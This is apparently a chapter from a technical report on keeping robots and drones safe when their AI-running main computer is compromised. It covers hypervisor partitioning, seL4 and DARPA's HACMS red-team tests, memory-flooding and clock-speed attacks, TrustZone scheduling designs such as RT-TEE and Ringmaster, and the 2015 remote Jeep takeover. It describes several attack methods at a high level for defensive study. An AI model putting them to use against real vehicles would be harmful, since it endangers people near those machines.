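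Designers can make forced stops harder to cause and less disruptive. The safety controller needs its own clock and sensors, and a way to check that stop messages from the network are genuine, but the red emergency-stop button must always work. Where possible, the controller should scale down a dangerous command instead of stopping the robot. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) blocks ordinary actions when it cannot verify them, but authorizes a few emergency actions in advance, such as releasing a dangerous grip or returning to a marked safe position. A robot that returns to a safe position at least doesn't block an aisle.

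Automatic restarts shorten the outage. If each of the 200 robots restarted from a clean copy in one minute, the fleet would soon be working again, though the intruder might return through the same flaw. The safety controller could allow two such restarts, then keep the robot off the network and limit it to work it can do alone. If the robot were taken over again, the controller would wait for a person to step in. These measures would not help against an attacker who works through the sensors or a false spoken warning. A hospital that depends on delivery robots would still need people who can carry the medicine when the robots stop, because making the safety controller slower to stop them would put patients and staff at greater risk.

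## Dividing one processor among trusted and untrusted software

A safety controller on its own chip is hard to attack from the main computer, but a second computer adds weight, cost and power consumption. Some designers therefore run the trusted and untrusted software on the same processor, with a thin layer of software underneath to keep them apart. That layer and much of the shared hardware become part of the trusted computing base.

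### Why share a chip

A second computer needs its own circuit board, memory and power supply. Nesti and colleagues consider this duplication a poor fit for machines with tight limits on size, weight and power.

Sharing a chip also speeds up communication, because the two sides can exchange data through memory. On a rover that Nesti and colleagues built, a 64-byte message went from one side to the other and back within 10 microseconds in more than 99% of 10,000 trials. Many drones instead connect the main computer to the autopilot with a serial cable, which typically sends 10 bits for each byte. At 921,600 bits per second, the same round trip takes at least

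2 × 64 × 10 / 921,600 s ≈ 1.4 ms,

or about 140 times as long. This makes no difference to a waypoint. But a neural network that balances a robot 500 times a second has only 2 ms for each round, and the cable would use up most of it.

### How a hypervisor divides a processor

A hypervisor is a thin layer of software that divides one processor among isolated operating systems. Each system runs in its own partition, called a virtual machine, much as it would on a separate computer. A separation kernel is an operating-system core that does little except keep programs apart and pass permitted messages between them. Some separation kernels can also serve as hypervisors.

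The most basic protection is private memory. Programs do not use the real addresses of the memory chips. The processor translates each address with tables that the operating system maintains, and a hypervisor adds a second set:

real address = H(L(program's address)).

Linux controls table L, so an intruder with root access can rewrite it. But H leads only to memory in Linux's own partition, so no change to L can give the intruder access to the safety controller's memory. The intruder can't rewrite H, because the processor lets only the hypervisor change it.

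The hypervisor also assigns devices. The safety partition gets the motor outputs and its own sensors, while Linux might get the camera and the Wi-Fi radio. The hypervisor can guarantee the safety partition processor time by giving it a whole core or a fixed share of one, such as 1 ms out of every 4. Linux cannot take that time, no matter how many programs an intruder starts.

The two sides still have to exchange messages, and an intruder can send anything the channel will carry. Designers therefore limit what it can carry. On the rover, Linux can write to one shared buffer and only read the other. A requested speed and turning rate take up a few bytes, and the safety partition can easily check both. If the channel also carried files or software updates, the safety partition would need much more code to handle them, and that code could contain more mistakes.

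### Devices that write to memory by themselves

Network adapters, cameras and graphics processors often use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without the processor copying each byte. Their writes bypass tables L and H. An intruder who controls a network adapter could therefore make it store incoming data in the safety controller's memory, and might overwrite a speed limit without breaking the hypervisor.

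Many chips have a unit, the IOMMU (or SMMU on Arm processors), that checks each device's memory accesses against a separate table. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* recommends one wherever Linux operates a device directly. Without one, trusted software has to operate the device for Linux, which is slower and adds the device's driver to the trusted computing base. This would be especially awkward for a graphics processor, because graphics drivers are large and the AI needs the processor to run at full speed.

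### The HACMS quadcopter

The most thorough public test of a separation kernel on real vehicles comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. According to *The HACMS program*, the project assumed that attackers knew the whole design, including the source code, but had no physical access, and that the hardware worked correctly.

At the start, a red team (professional hackers whose job was to attack the vehicles) examined an ordinary hobby quadcopter. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised it "trivially" in several ways. For example, its radio link was unencrypted, so the attackers could take it over.

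The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter with two computers. The flight computer read the motion sensors and controlled the motors. The mission computer handled the camera and communication with the ground, and it ran seL4, a separation kernel with mathematical proofs of its behaviour. The camera software ran under Linux in a virtual machine, while separate partitions handled encryption and the connection to the flight computer. According to the project's final report, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the only data Linux could pass to the rest of the system were boxes marking where objects appeared in the picture.

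In April 2017 the team staged two flights to compare an insecure version with the finished one. In both, attackers got into Linux through the camera's Wi-Fi link. The insecure version also had a virtual machine, but a flaw in its isolation let the attackers reach memory outside it and replace the encryption keys. This cut off the ground station and gave them control, and they landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory".

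On the finished version, they saw only blank memory outside the virtual machine. They then ran a program that copies itself until it overwhelms the computer, which crashed Linux and the camera software, but the radio link and flight controls kept working. The operator restarted Linux over the secure link, restored the camera within seconds, and landed safely.

### Root access on the Little Bird

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a 4,700-pound (2,100 kg) helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team broke into its original software within an hour through configuration and memory errors in other companies' components. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

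The original mission computer ran about 87,000 lines of code as one application on Linux. Boeing's engineers changed it in stages:

1. They moved the whole application into one virtual machine on seL4. This added no security, but made the next step possible.
2. They split the application into partitions. The camera software and the data recorder stayed under Linux, each in its own virtual machine.
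3. They rewrote the functions that affect flight as smaller programs running directly on seL4, and added a check that commands came from an authorized ground station.

They also had to replace the processor, because the old one lacked the hardware that seL4 needs to isolate virtual machines.

The red team then had six weeks to attack the new version and failed, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. For the next test, the builders gave the team root access to the camera's Linux partition, along with all the code and documentation. The attackers could run any program inside the partition and send false data to the mission manager, a trusted program that used the camera's results. They could not get into other partitions or disrupt anything outside their own. They had no direct route to the flight computer, and the mission manager checked the data it received from the camera partition.

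The final demonstration took place on 9 February 2017, with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA describes it as the red team trying again in mid-flight, but Rockwell Collins's account suggests it was more scripted, with two prepared attacks. The first used a malicious USB device plugged into the data recorder. Its virus spread to the camera controls on the old software and kept folding the camera away, but it stayed in the recorder's partition on the new software.

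For the second attack, Boeing altered the camera software to report a false target on a mountain just outside the permitted area. The helicopter had a mode in which it circled whatever point the camera was pointed at. seL4 did not block the false data because it came through a permitted channel, so even perfect isolation would not have kept the helicopter inside the area on its own. A separate geofence program compared the helicopter's position and velocity with the boundary and made the helicopter hold its position before it crossed.

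At the end of HACMS, the red team found no isolation failures in the verified components and called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". However, the project treated every command from an authorized user as legitimate, even a command to crash, and excluded radio jamming from its scope. Both aircraft also kept their flight controls on a separate computer. HACMS therefore shows that seL4 can protect the route to a flight computer from a hostile Linux partition, but it did not test an aircraft whose flight controls and Linux share a chip.

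### What the seL4 proofs cover

The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C. Its central, computer-checked proof shows that the code does only what a mathematical specification allows. Further proofs show that the specification keeps partitions apart.

seL4 tracks permissions with capabilities. Each capability names one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and what its holder may do with it. If W(A) is everything that the designer's policy lets partition A change, the integrity theorem amounts to

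if x is not in W(A), then x_after = x_before

for any step that A takes. It makes no assumption about A's program, so it covers an intruder's software too. Another theorem shows that A can never gain permissions beyond the policy. A third, which needs a stricter configuration, shows that A cannot learn another partition's data without permission.

The proofs available at the time did not fully support DARPA's claim that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition. The helicopter used an Intel Core i7, and for 64-bit processors of that type the project had verified a detailed design but not the C code. The complete chain of proofs, down to the binary program, existed for a version of seL4 on an older type of Arm processor, so the red team's failure to break out is better evidence of the helicopter's security than the proofs are.

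The proofs also depend on things outside the kernel's code. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) lists three limitations: nobody had yet verified how the kernel starts up, the proofs used a simplified model of the memory hardware and caches, and they did not rule out timing channels, which let an intruder infer a secret, such as an encryption key, from how long operations take. Rockwell Collins also excludes hardware attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change. Devices that use DMA need their own restrictions. If a designer mistakenly gives Linux access to the motors, seL4 will allow that access.

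### seL4 since HACMS

DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021 and challenged visitors to steal it. Nobody succeeded, according to the seL4 project's website. A weekend challenge is weaker evidence than six weeks of attacks with access to the source code, but it did involve new attackers. DARPA says it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

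More recent work aims to protect existing software with little effort. Collins Aerospace (2025) moved flight software into a virtual machine on seL4 without changing its source code, and compared the resulting flight with the expected one. The company lists a smaller attack surface as a benefit, since only one interface remained open. But this resembles the first stage of the Little Bird conversion, and an intruder who got through that interface would still control all the flight software behind it. Splitting the software up would therefore be more valuable.

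*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) combines seL4 with programs that monitor a drone's behaviour during flight. The design fits existing drones and secures MAVLink, the protocol that many of them use to communicate with the ground. Like the Little Bird's geofence, the monitors can catch harmful behaviour that doesn't break any isolation rules.

### A neural network and its monitor on one chip

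Nesti and colleagues at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa put the AI and the motor control on the same chip. Their hypervisor, CLARE, comes from Accelerat, a company in which three of the seven authors declare a financial interest. One partition runs a neural network under Linux, while the other reads the sensors, drives the motors, and contains the monitor and backup controller of a Simplex architecture.

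In the pendulum version, Linux runs on three processor cores and the safety partition runs a small real-time operating system on another. Linux cannot reach the motor or the sensors directly. Every 4 ms, the safety partition sends the pendulum's state to the neural network and collects a command. The slowest of 10,000 measured rounds took 3.976 ms, which left 24 microseconds to spare. The monitor also checks that a fresh command has arrived, so it can switch to the backup if Linux sends one late or not at all.

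The rover gives each partition two cores. The motors and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, connect to the safety partition. Linux gets the camera and the internet connection. As the rover nears an obstacle, the safety partition limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a person confirms that it may continue.

The 2026 journal version reports these tests:

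| Machine | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | A push that the network could not correct | The backup steadied it |
| Rover | The network's output set to near top speed, about 3 m/s, towards a wall | The speed limits kept it from colliding |
| Rover | A cardboard box thrown in front of it | The monitor ordered a stop within 100 ms |
| Rover | The network's speed commands doubled, to a maximum of 2 m/s | The safety partition slowed it near walls, and it finished the course |

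In the last test, which Nesti and colleagues call a simulated attack, an outside user sent a multiplier to the Linux partition through a function the team built for this purpose. They concede that it "might not be a proper cyber-attack". The published tests are good evidence that the monitor handles bad commands, but they do not test the isolation between the partitions, because nobody with root access on Linux tried to break out of that partition or interfere with the other one.

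An intruder might also exploit some of the design's assumptions. The team kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small, partly because the network's commands never exceed 1 m/s. An intruder can command higher speeds, and one successful run at up to 2 m/s is weak evidence that the rover would be safe at 3 m/s in a corridor two metres wide. On the pendulum, the monitor checks the current state without predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could in theory push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. This never happened in their experiments, but an intruder could wait until the pendulum was near the edge of its envelope and then send the worst possible command.

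The rover's safety partition runs the same version of Ubuntu Linux as the untrusted side because this made sensor drivers easier to find. The team removed internet access and unnecessary services, but the trusted computing base still includes a Linux kernel and ROS 2, a large collection of robot software that the team says sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The pendulum's small operating system is a much better choice for a safety controller, though a designer may have to write more of the drivers.

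### Starving the safety controller of memory

Partitions with separate areas of memory usually still share the memory chips and the connection to them. A program that reads and writes as fast as it can on one core can therefore make the other cores wait.

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) shows how this affects a drone. The quadcopter, ContainerDrone, used a Raspberry Pi 3, a small computer with four cores. The untrusted software ran on its own core in a container, which gives programs a restricted view of the system but shares the host's Linux kernel.

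While the drone was flying, the team started a program in the container that continuously read or wrote a large block of memory. It was the only program there, so the controller flying the drone must have been running outside the container, on the other cores. The drone began to drift at once and soon crashed, although the attacker never left the container or sent the motors a command. (The paper gives the start of the attack as 15 seconds into the recording in one place and 10 in another.)

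The team repeated the flight with MemGuard, a program that counts how often each core accesses memory. When a core has used its allowance, MemGuard makes it wait for the next period. If each access moves 64 bytes, the highest rate is

N × 64 bytes / T,

where N is the allowance and T is the length of a period. An allowance of 5,000 accesses per millisecond, for example, permits 320 MB per second. With such a cap in place, the drone wobbled briefly and then steadied.

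Chen and colleagues also flooded the flight software with network messages, which made the drone fly in widening circles. The monitor cut off the messages and switched to the backup controller, which brought the drone back under control. The backup also took over when the team shut down the main controller mid-flight.

None of these tests covers an attacker who escapes from the container. Chen and colleagues assume this can't happen and recommend a verified operating system for the host, though their prototype used Linux. That assumption looks weak because researchers now find kernel flaws so often. The interference can also occur between partitions under a hypervisor, because they can share a memory connection in the same way.

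CLARE can reserve memory bandwidth and divide up the cache, the small, fast memory close to the cores. But the published experiments do not include a hostile program flooding the memory with requests. Capping memory bandwidth also slows down neural networks, which need a lot of data from memory. If the network runs on a graphics processor, the designer has to limit that processor's memory accesses too, because counting only the main cores' accesses would miss them.

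### Clock speed and voltage

Processors save energy by lowering their clock speed and voltage, and Linux often decides when to do so. On many chips, several cores share a clock or power supply. If the safety partition's core shares either with Linux's cores, an intruder on Linux may be able to slow it down without accessing the partition's memory.

A simple controller can run much more slowly and still finish on time. On the Sant'Anna pendulum, the safety partition's measured steps for reading sensors, exchanging data and checking the state took at most 13 microseconds in total out of a 4 ms cycle, so they would finish well within the cycle even at a tenth of the speed. A backup controller that balances a humanoid would probably have much less spare time.

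Voltage is more worrying because the processor can produce wrong results if its voltage is too low for its clock speed, and spare time in the schedule does not prevent these errors. Researchers have used software to cause them on phone and laptop processors. Nobody appears to have published a similar attack on a partitioned robot or drone, so the practical risk is hard to judge.

The hypervisor should take these controls away from Linux. It can fix the clock speed and voltage, or accept requests to change them only within a range that the manufacturer has tested. It should also control requests to restart or switch off the whole chip, because an intruder could otherwise use them to stop the safety controller.

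### Safety islands

A safety island is a small group of processor cores on the same piece of silicon as the main processor, but with much of its supporting hardware separate. It costs less space than a second chip and shares less than a partition does. Designs vary, but the usual differences are these:

| Safety controller runs in | Operating-system kernel | Main memory connection | Clock and power |
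|---|---|---|---|
| The host outside a container | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| A hypervisor partition | Separate | Shared | Often shared |
| A safety island | Separate | Often separate | Separate |
| A safety microcontroller | Separate | Separate | Separate, though often from the same battery |

The chipmaker NVIDIA includes a safety island in IGX Thor, a computer module for robots and industrial machines. The company says the island has its own power, clocks and input and output connections, is physically isolated from the main cores, and is capable of SIL 3. That rating, the second-highest of four levels in the safety standard IEC 61508, mainly concerns malfunctions rather than attacks.

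NVIDIA's safety system for the module, Halos for Robotics, comes with two versions of its core software. One relies on Linux with the safety island and a separate safety microcontroller. The other adds a hypervisor and runs the AI on Linux and the safety functions on QNX, a real-time operating system. Both are in early access. NVIDIA also lists monitors for clock speed, voltage and temperature, and units that restrict memory access. These are sensible answers to the problems of a shared chip, but the claims are NVIDIA's own, and its announcement reports no test with an intruder on the Linux side. Agility is adopting IGX Thor and Halos for the system that detects people near its humanoid, Digit.

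One of NVIDIA's examples shows how an isolated controller could still make a dangerous decision. Cameras in a warehouse watch a loading area, and AI software tells the safety island whether anyone is there. When a forklift is inside a trailer and the software reports that the area is empty, the island temporarily switches off the forklift's own obstacle protection, which would otherwise keep mistaking the trailer's walls for obstacles.

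NVIDIA's software checks for blocked cameras, poor lighting and late messages. But an intruder who controlled the AI software might report an empty loading area while a worker was walking into it. The island, working as designed, would then switch off the protection. A light curtain across the entrance, wired directly to the island, would let the island check for people without relying on the main computer.

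## Keeping time-critical code running under a hostile operating system

A hypervisor divides a processor in software, but most Arm processors in phones and robots also have a division built into the hardware, called TrustZone. The Rockchip processor in the Unitree G1 is one of these, although the G1's balance program runs on ordinary Linux. Phones use TrustZone to guard secrets. Keeping a machine under control also requires programs to run on time, and a program that no intruder can read or alter may still run too late.

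### Two worlds on one processor

TrustZone gives each processor core two states, the normal world and the secure world. Linux and its programs run in the normal world, while the secure world runs a small operating system and a few programs of its own. The hardware labels every memory access with the world it came from, and a memory controller blocks the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory. The chip can also reserve devices for the secure world, along with their interrupts, which are signals that make a processor pause its current work to handle an event. An intruder with root access still can't get past these barriers, because the whole Linux kernel runs in the normal world.

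A core switches between worlds through a small monitor program that runs at the chip's highest privilege level. The monitor saves the core's working values for the current world and loads those for the other.

On phones, the secure world typically holds a trusted execution environment that protects cryptographic keys and copyrighted films, according to Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020). They also note that attackers have broken into these environments many times through flaws in their software. TrustZone keeps Linux out of the secure world's memory, but it can't fix bugs in the code that handles Linux's requests.

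### A genuine command that comes too late

Usually, Linux starts every exchange with the secure world. For example, a Linux program requests a fingerprint check, and the secure world performs it and returns the result. If an intruder on Linux blocks the request, the phone stays locked and its secrets are safe.

A drone can't wait like that. Suppose it is flying at 10 m/s when its lidar first detects a wall 15 m ahead, and it can brake at 5 m/s². It needs

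(10 m/s)² / (2 × 5 m/s²) = 10 m

to stop, so the braking command has to take effect within half a second. If an intruder holds the obstacle-avoidance program back for 0.7 seconds, the drone has only 8 m left and hits the wall at

√(10² − 2 × 5 × 8) ≈ 4.5 m/s.

The intruder has not read or changed anything in the protected program.

Ordinary trusted execution environments provide confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data) and integrity (they can't alter it), but not availability. Availability means that a program can run and use its devices when it needs to, and these environments leave that to the operating system. Habeeb and Chen point out, for example, that if Linux manages a protected program's memory, it can delay the program by taking slightly too long to supply each block.

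Even a trusted clock may not help. Intel's SGX, another kind of trusted execution environment, can give a protected program the time in encrypted messages that pass through the operating system. The operating system can't alter these messages, but researchers showed that it could delay them until the time they contained was out of date.

### What availability requires

The secure side needs several things that a phone's trusted environment can do without:

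- A timer that Linux cannot switch off or mask (tell the processor to ignore). When it fires, the core leaves Linux, whatever Linux is doing.
- A scheduler of its own, the part of an operating system that decides which program runs next.
- Sole control of the ports that connect to the critical sensors and actuators.
- A trustworthy measure of elapsed time, which Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time Availability in Safety-Critical Cyber-physical Systems*, list separately from the timer.
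- Control over the chip's power, voltage and clock speed.

Habeeb and Chen rule out SGX because it relies on the ordinary kernel for devices and interrupts. Many Arm chips can meet the requirements. They have a separate timer that only secure-world software can set, and its interrupt goes straight to the monitor level. The secure operating system then saves Linux's state, runs the protected program and resumes Linux. Linux still schedules its own programs, but the secure operating system schedules all of Linux as one task among several.

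Code in the secure world can also disrupt time-critical code in the normal world. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) deals with secure services that nothing can interrupt. While one of them runs, a real-time operating system in the normal world misses the regular ticks it uses to keep time. If a drone's autopilot runs in the normal world, a long security check could therefore disturb the flight. Designers have to limit how long each world can hold the processor.

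### RT-TEE and its two schedulers

RT-TEE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) was an early design that met these conditions. It builds on OP-TEE, a widely used open-source operating system for the secure world, and schedules in two layers. The top layer divides processor time between the worlds, and a second scheduler in each world divides that world's share among its programs. The trusted computing base includes the top layer and the secure world's scheduler, but not Linux's scheduler, which is much more complicated.

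A guaranteed share of the processor isn't enough by itself. If the secure world gets a budget of C in every period of length T, the longest it may have to wait is

2 × (T − C),

because it might run at the very start of one period and the very end of the next. With 1 ms in every 5 ms, the wait can reach 8 ms. An autopilot that works 400 times a second has only 2.5 ms per round and would miss several. With 0.2 ms in every 1 ms, the share is still 20%, but the longest wait drops to 1.6 ms. The price is more switching between worlds.

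Device drivers were a harder problem because a full driver can be very large, and moving it into the secure world would enlarge the trusted computing base. But a control program tends to read the same sensor the same way every round, so Wang and colleagues recorded the messages that a full driver exchanged with a device and had a very small driver replay them. One monitor checks which device addresses each program uses, and another stops untrusted programs from occupying a shared connection for too long.

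However, a recording works only for the device it came from. The one example in the published code reads a barometer's built-in memory and works only on the hardware named in the paper. *Minimum Viable Device Drivers for ARM TrustZone* (2021) uses the same record-and-replay idea. *μUSB* (2026) still describes TrustZone as lacking support for USB devices, whose drivers are too complex to move inside it, and proposes a more flexible kind of recording. This gap matters for robots because many connect their cameras by USB.

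The team tested RT-TEE on a simulated rover and plane, and on a quadcopter both in simulation and in the air. In a later demonstration, *Demo* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an intruder on Linux halved the processor's clock speed while a simulated drone was working out its position. A calculation that normally takes 6 ms and must run every 10 ms would then take 12 ms, so it could not keep up. With an ordinary version of OP-TEE, the drone went more than 3 metres off course, far enough to hit machinery in the factory hall. RT-TEE blocked any reduction in clock speed while critical programs were running, and the error stayed small.

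The demonstration used sensor data from a recorded flight, so the crash is inferred from the size of the error. It still confirms that control over clock speed is one of the requirements.

RT-TEE protects programs on the main processor cores, but a drone or car usually detects objects on its graphics processor. *Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2023) presents AvaGPU, a system that extends the guarantee to that processor. AvaGPU can interrupt a less urgent graphics task to make room for a critical one, and it splits the graphics driver so that only a small part has to be trusted. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a common robot computer, it added an average of 15.87% to running time. That slowdown seems acceptable if it keeps an obstacle detector working, though a neural network that already uses nearly all of its allotted time would have to be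 made smaller.

### Ringmaster asks without waiting

A protected program that can't use Linux has no file or network access unless someone reimplements those services for the secure world. Ringmaster, which Habeeb, Chen and two colleagues published in January 2026, lets the program use Linux's services without depending on them.

The design relies on io_uring, a Linux feature that lets a program make requests to the operating system without waiting for the answers. An ordinary request, or system call, stops the program until the answer arrives, so whoever controls Linux decides when the program continues. With io_uring, the program writes its request into a queue in shared memory and carries on. Linux puts the answer into a second queue, which the program checks when it has time.

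Ringmaster makes both queues accessible from the secure world. A planning program in the secure world can then work in rounds:

1. Read the sensors on its own ports.
2. Take any answers from Linux out of the queue, up to a fixed number.
3. Calculate the next command and send it through its own port.
4. Put new requests in the queue, such as one to save a flight log.
5. Give up the remaining processor time until the next round.

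If Linux stops answering, step 2 finds an empty queue and the other steps run as before. The fixed number prevents a hostile Linux from keeping the program busy with an endless stream of answers.

Habeeb and Chen divide the services according to what would happen if Linux withheld or falsified them:

| Service | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time and the clock | Secure world | Linux could stop the program |
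| Memory management | Secure world | Linux could tamper with it, or learn secrets from the pattern of use |
| Random numbers | Secure world | Predictable numbers would let an attacker reuse old encrypted messages |
| Serial, CAN and similar ports | Secure world | Sensors and actuators must stay within reach |
| Files and network | Linux | The drivers are large, and most programs already expect an unreliable network |

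The drivers for the critical ports are small, and the team found well-tested open-source versions. The protected program encrypts its network traffic and stored files, so Linux can lose or delay the data but can't read it or change it unnoticed.

Linux can change the contents of the shared memory at any moment, so Ringmaster's software keeps its own record of each request and ignores any answer that doesn't match one. It also never waits for Linux to release a lock, and every loop that reads the queues has a fixed limit.

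The secure operating system comes from PARTEE, which the same researchers presented in 2025. PARTEE is built to run several protected programs at once, which gives an intruder another way to cause delays, because Linux could start one protected program after another until no time or memory was left. PARTEE enforces a time budget for each program and keeps separate internal records for each, so that one cannot fill up the space another needs. Ringmaster adds a rule that a program must give part of its own time and memory to any program it starts.

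### The timeliness game

Habeeb and Chen define their guarantee as a game between two players, Eve and Alice. Eve controls the Linux kernel, though the secure world can still interrupt her. Alice, the protected program, has to send a valid message to a serial device before a deadline T, but Eve is holding the message Alice would like to send.

Alice can test whether a message is valid, and she has a valid backup message of her own. She needs at most T/2 to check a message and send it. The platform wins if Alice sends Eve's message whenever Eve delivers a valid one within the first T/2.

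Suppose the time-critical code must send a message within 20 ms, and sending takes up to 10 ms. If the operating system delivers a valid message after 8 ms, the code sends it by 18 ms at the latest. If nothing has arrived after 10 ms, the code sends a backup message and still meets the deadline. With an ordinary system call, it would miss the deadline because it would still be waiting for the operating system.

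The game guarantees only that a valid message goes out on time. If Alice's test accepts a waypoint inside a building, she will send the drone there on time. The backup message, like any backup controller, requires somebody to decide in advance what a drone should do when it has no instructions.

### Three ways to crash Linux in flight

The team tested Ringmaster on a quadcopter with two computers. A CubePilot Orange autopilot kept the aircraft stable, while the main computer, a Raspberry Pi 4B, planned the path and sent it to the autopilot over a serial line. The planner received goals by radio from a ground station and used a lidar to avoid obstacles.

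Without protection, any program on the Raspberry Pi could crash the drone, because the autopilot accepted any command sent over the serial line. These included manual control commands and a forced disarm, which stops the motors. When the team repeated the mission with Ringmaster controlling the serial port, the compromised Linux system could no longer send such commands, and the drone flew its planned route.

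In the second experiment, the drone's path led towards an object that the lidar could not detect at first. The planner had to detect it in flight and steer around it. For safety, the path was planned as a near miss.

The team first ran the planner as an ordinary Linux program and killed it after the mission had begun. The drone failed to avoid the object. Its autopilot was still working but received no commands to change course.

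Then they moved the planner, the lidar and the serial port into the protected environment. They killed the Linux process that handles the planner's requests, used up the system's resources, and finally crashed Linux. None of this made the drone "hit" the object.

This is good evidence for the central idea, but the builders were attacking their own design and didn't report the number of flights. The HACMS red team, by comparison, spent six weeks on the Little Bird. The autopilot also had its own computer, so the experiment doesn't show whether protected code on a shared chip can keep a drone upright. That task has much tighter deadlines than planning a path.

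Habeeb and Chen's work also does not test TrustZone's memory barrier. The Raspberry Pi 4B lacks the controller that separates the memory of the secure and normal worlds, so they used a second set of address tables, much as a hypervisor does. They consider that kind of isolation well understood and focused on the new connection to Linux.

### Throughput and delay

For large transfers, the protection costs almost nothing. These are the speeds Habeeb and Chen measured when many requests were under way at once (a MiB is about a million bytes):

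| Task | Ordinary Linux program | Ringmaster |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 947 MiB/s | 937 MiB/s |
| Writing a file | 826 MiB/s | 804 MiB/s |
| Receiving over the network | 111 MiB/s | 111 MiB/s |

That is an overhead of 0 to 3%, and it is enough for a drone to record detailed sensor data. There was no significant slowdown in pure calculation either.

Single requests slow down more. Opening a file took 16.8 microseconds on average, compared with 14.3 on ordinary Linux, and asking for a file's details took 12.9 instead of 4.7. Passing data back and forth between programs through a pipe took 2.8 times as long, because each step had to finish before the next could begin. In the worst case, deleting a small file took 4.1 milliseconds, while ordinary Linux never needed more than about 0.5. That would be longer than a full cycle of a drone's autopilot, but it would delay only a program that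 waits for the result.

The team measured all this with one processor core reserved for the protected program and the others left to Linux. On the four-core Raspberry Pi, that is a quarter of the main processor. Habeeb and Chen criticize the Jailhouse hypervisor for also tying up a whole core. Ringmaster can share a core between Linux and protected programs, but the figures don't show how much sharing would slow either one.

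### What the guarantee leaves out

Habeeb and Chen exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connection of a stolen drone. They also exclude side-channel attacks, in which an intruder infers secrets from power use or traces in the processor's cache.

A third exclusion, competition for shared hardware, matters more for a moving machine. The half-deadline that Alice needs for her work already allows for slow memory, but not for an intruder who deliberately makes it slower. A flood of memory requests brought down the ContainerDrone quadcopter without breaking any isolation. Habeeb and Chen leave such interference to other tools, and they don't specify whether their "resource draining" test included a flood of this kind. A designer using Ringmaster on a real machine would need to add a cap on memory traffic.

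The firmware must also be configured to reject requests from Linux to switch off the chip or lower its clock speed, as it was in RT-TEE.

The secure operating system has about 28,000 lines of code and the library that handles the queues has another 1,200, compared with nearly 40 million in Linux. These figures slightly understate the code Ringmaster depends on, since a program that needs the full set of standard C functions brings in a further 93,000 lines. Those lines run inside the protected program, where a mistake can still ruin its control of the machine. Ringmaster also has no mathematical proof like seL4's and, according to its paper, relies on testing.

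### Why few machines use it

Most deployed machines seem to use trusted execution environments only for cryptography and secure boot, which checks at start-up that the software is genuine. Habeeb and Chen base this observation partly on a security report by the drone maker DJI. Secure boot can keep an altered system from starting, but it doesn't stop an intruder from breaking into a genuine system after start-up.

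Trusted environments that are easy to program leave timing to Linux, while those that guarantee timing offer so few services that small changes take a lot of work. Ringmaster is an attempt to combine easy programming with guaranteed timing, and it can run many existing programs without changes to their source code. Programs that have to meet deadlines still need some editing so that they stop waiting for an answer after a set time. Ringmaster also needs extra operations in the Linux kernel, which somebody would have to maintain through years of kernel updates.

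Access to the secure world is another obstacle. *PARTEMU* (Harrison, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that manufacturers lock it so that only code approved by a trusted party can run there. This makes sense on a phone that stores payment keys, but a small robotics company that buys a finished computer board may be unable to put its own controller in the secure world, even if the chip has all the necessary hardware.

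Another project, presented at FOSDEM in *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn't able to*, adds a real-time scheduler to OP-TEE. *FC-TEE* isolates the most important tasks on low-cost drone flight controllers. In tests on a real quadrotor, its average overhead was 2.7%.

A separate microcontroller is the simpler choice for a delivery robot that only needs a speed cap. TrustZone is more attractive when the critical program, such as a path planner, needs a fast processor, stored maps and a network connection. Such a program would be difficult to fit on a small chip, and an intruder could switch it off in mid-flight if it ran on Linux.

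## How separate controllers have been reached and reprogrammed

A safety controller on its own chip protects a machine only if the main computer can neither rewrite the chip's program nor imitate a part the chip trusts. Cars and chemical plants have had separate controllers for decades, and both researchers and real attackers have got past them, often through a function the maker had added for updates or repairs.

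### The Jeep's two chips

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of parts of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. They got in through the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen. Their paper, *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), describes the unit's two chips. The main chip ran the radio, the screen and the internet connection but could not send CAN messages. A microcontroller next to it sent them, and it was connected to both of the car's CAN buses, including the one that linked the brakes, steering and engine.

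A service on the main chip required no password and accepted commands from any device on Sprint's US mobile network, so Valasek, in Pittsburgh, could contact the Jeep in St. Louis.

The microcontroller was a weaker barrier than it should have been. The main chip could install new firmware on it, as it normally did during an update from a USB stick, and the microcontroller did not check who had written that firmware. The researchers spent several weeks working out how the original firmware worked, then installed a modified version that sent any CAN message they chose.

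A CAN message carries a label for its content but no proof of its sender, so the head unit could now imitate any other control unit in the car. What it could do depended on whether it sent ordinary messages, which control units exchange all the time, or diagnostic messages, which are commands for mechanics. Most of the Jeep's control units ignored diagnostic messages above 5 to 10 mph (8 to 16 km/h).

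| Function | Kind of message | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Turn signals, door locks, rev counter | Ordinary | No limit mentioned |
| Stopping the engine | Diagnostic | Low only |
| Disabling the brakes | Diagnostic | Low only |
| Turning the steering wheel | Ordinary, after a diagnostic one | Low only |

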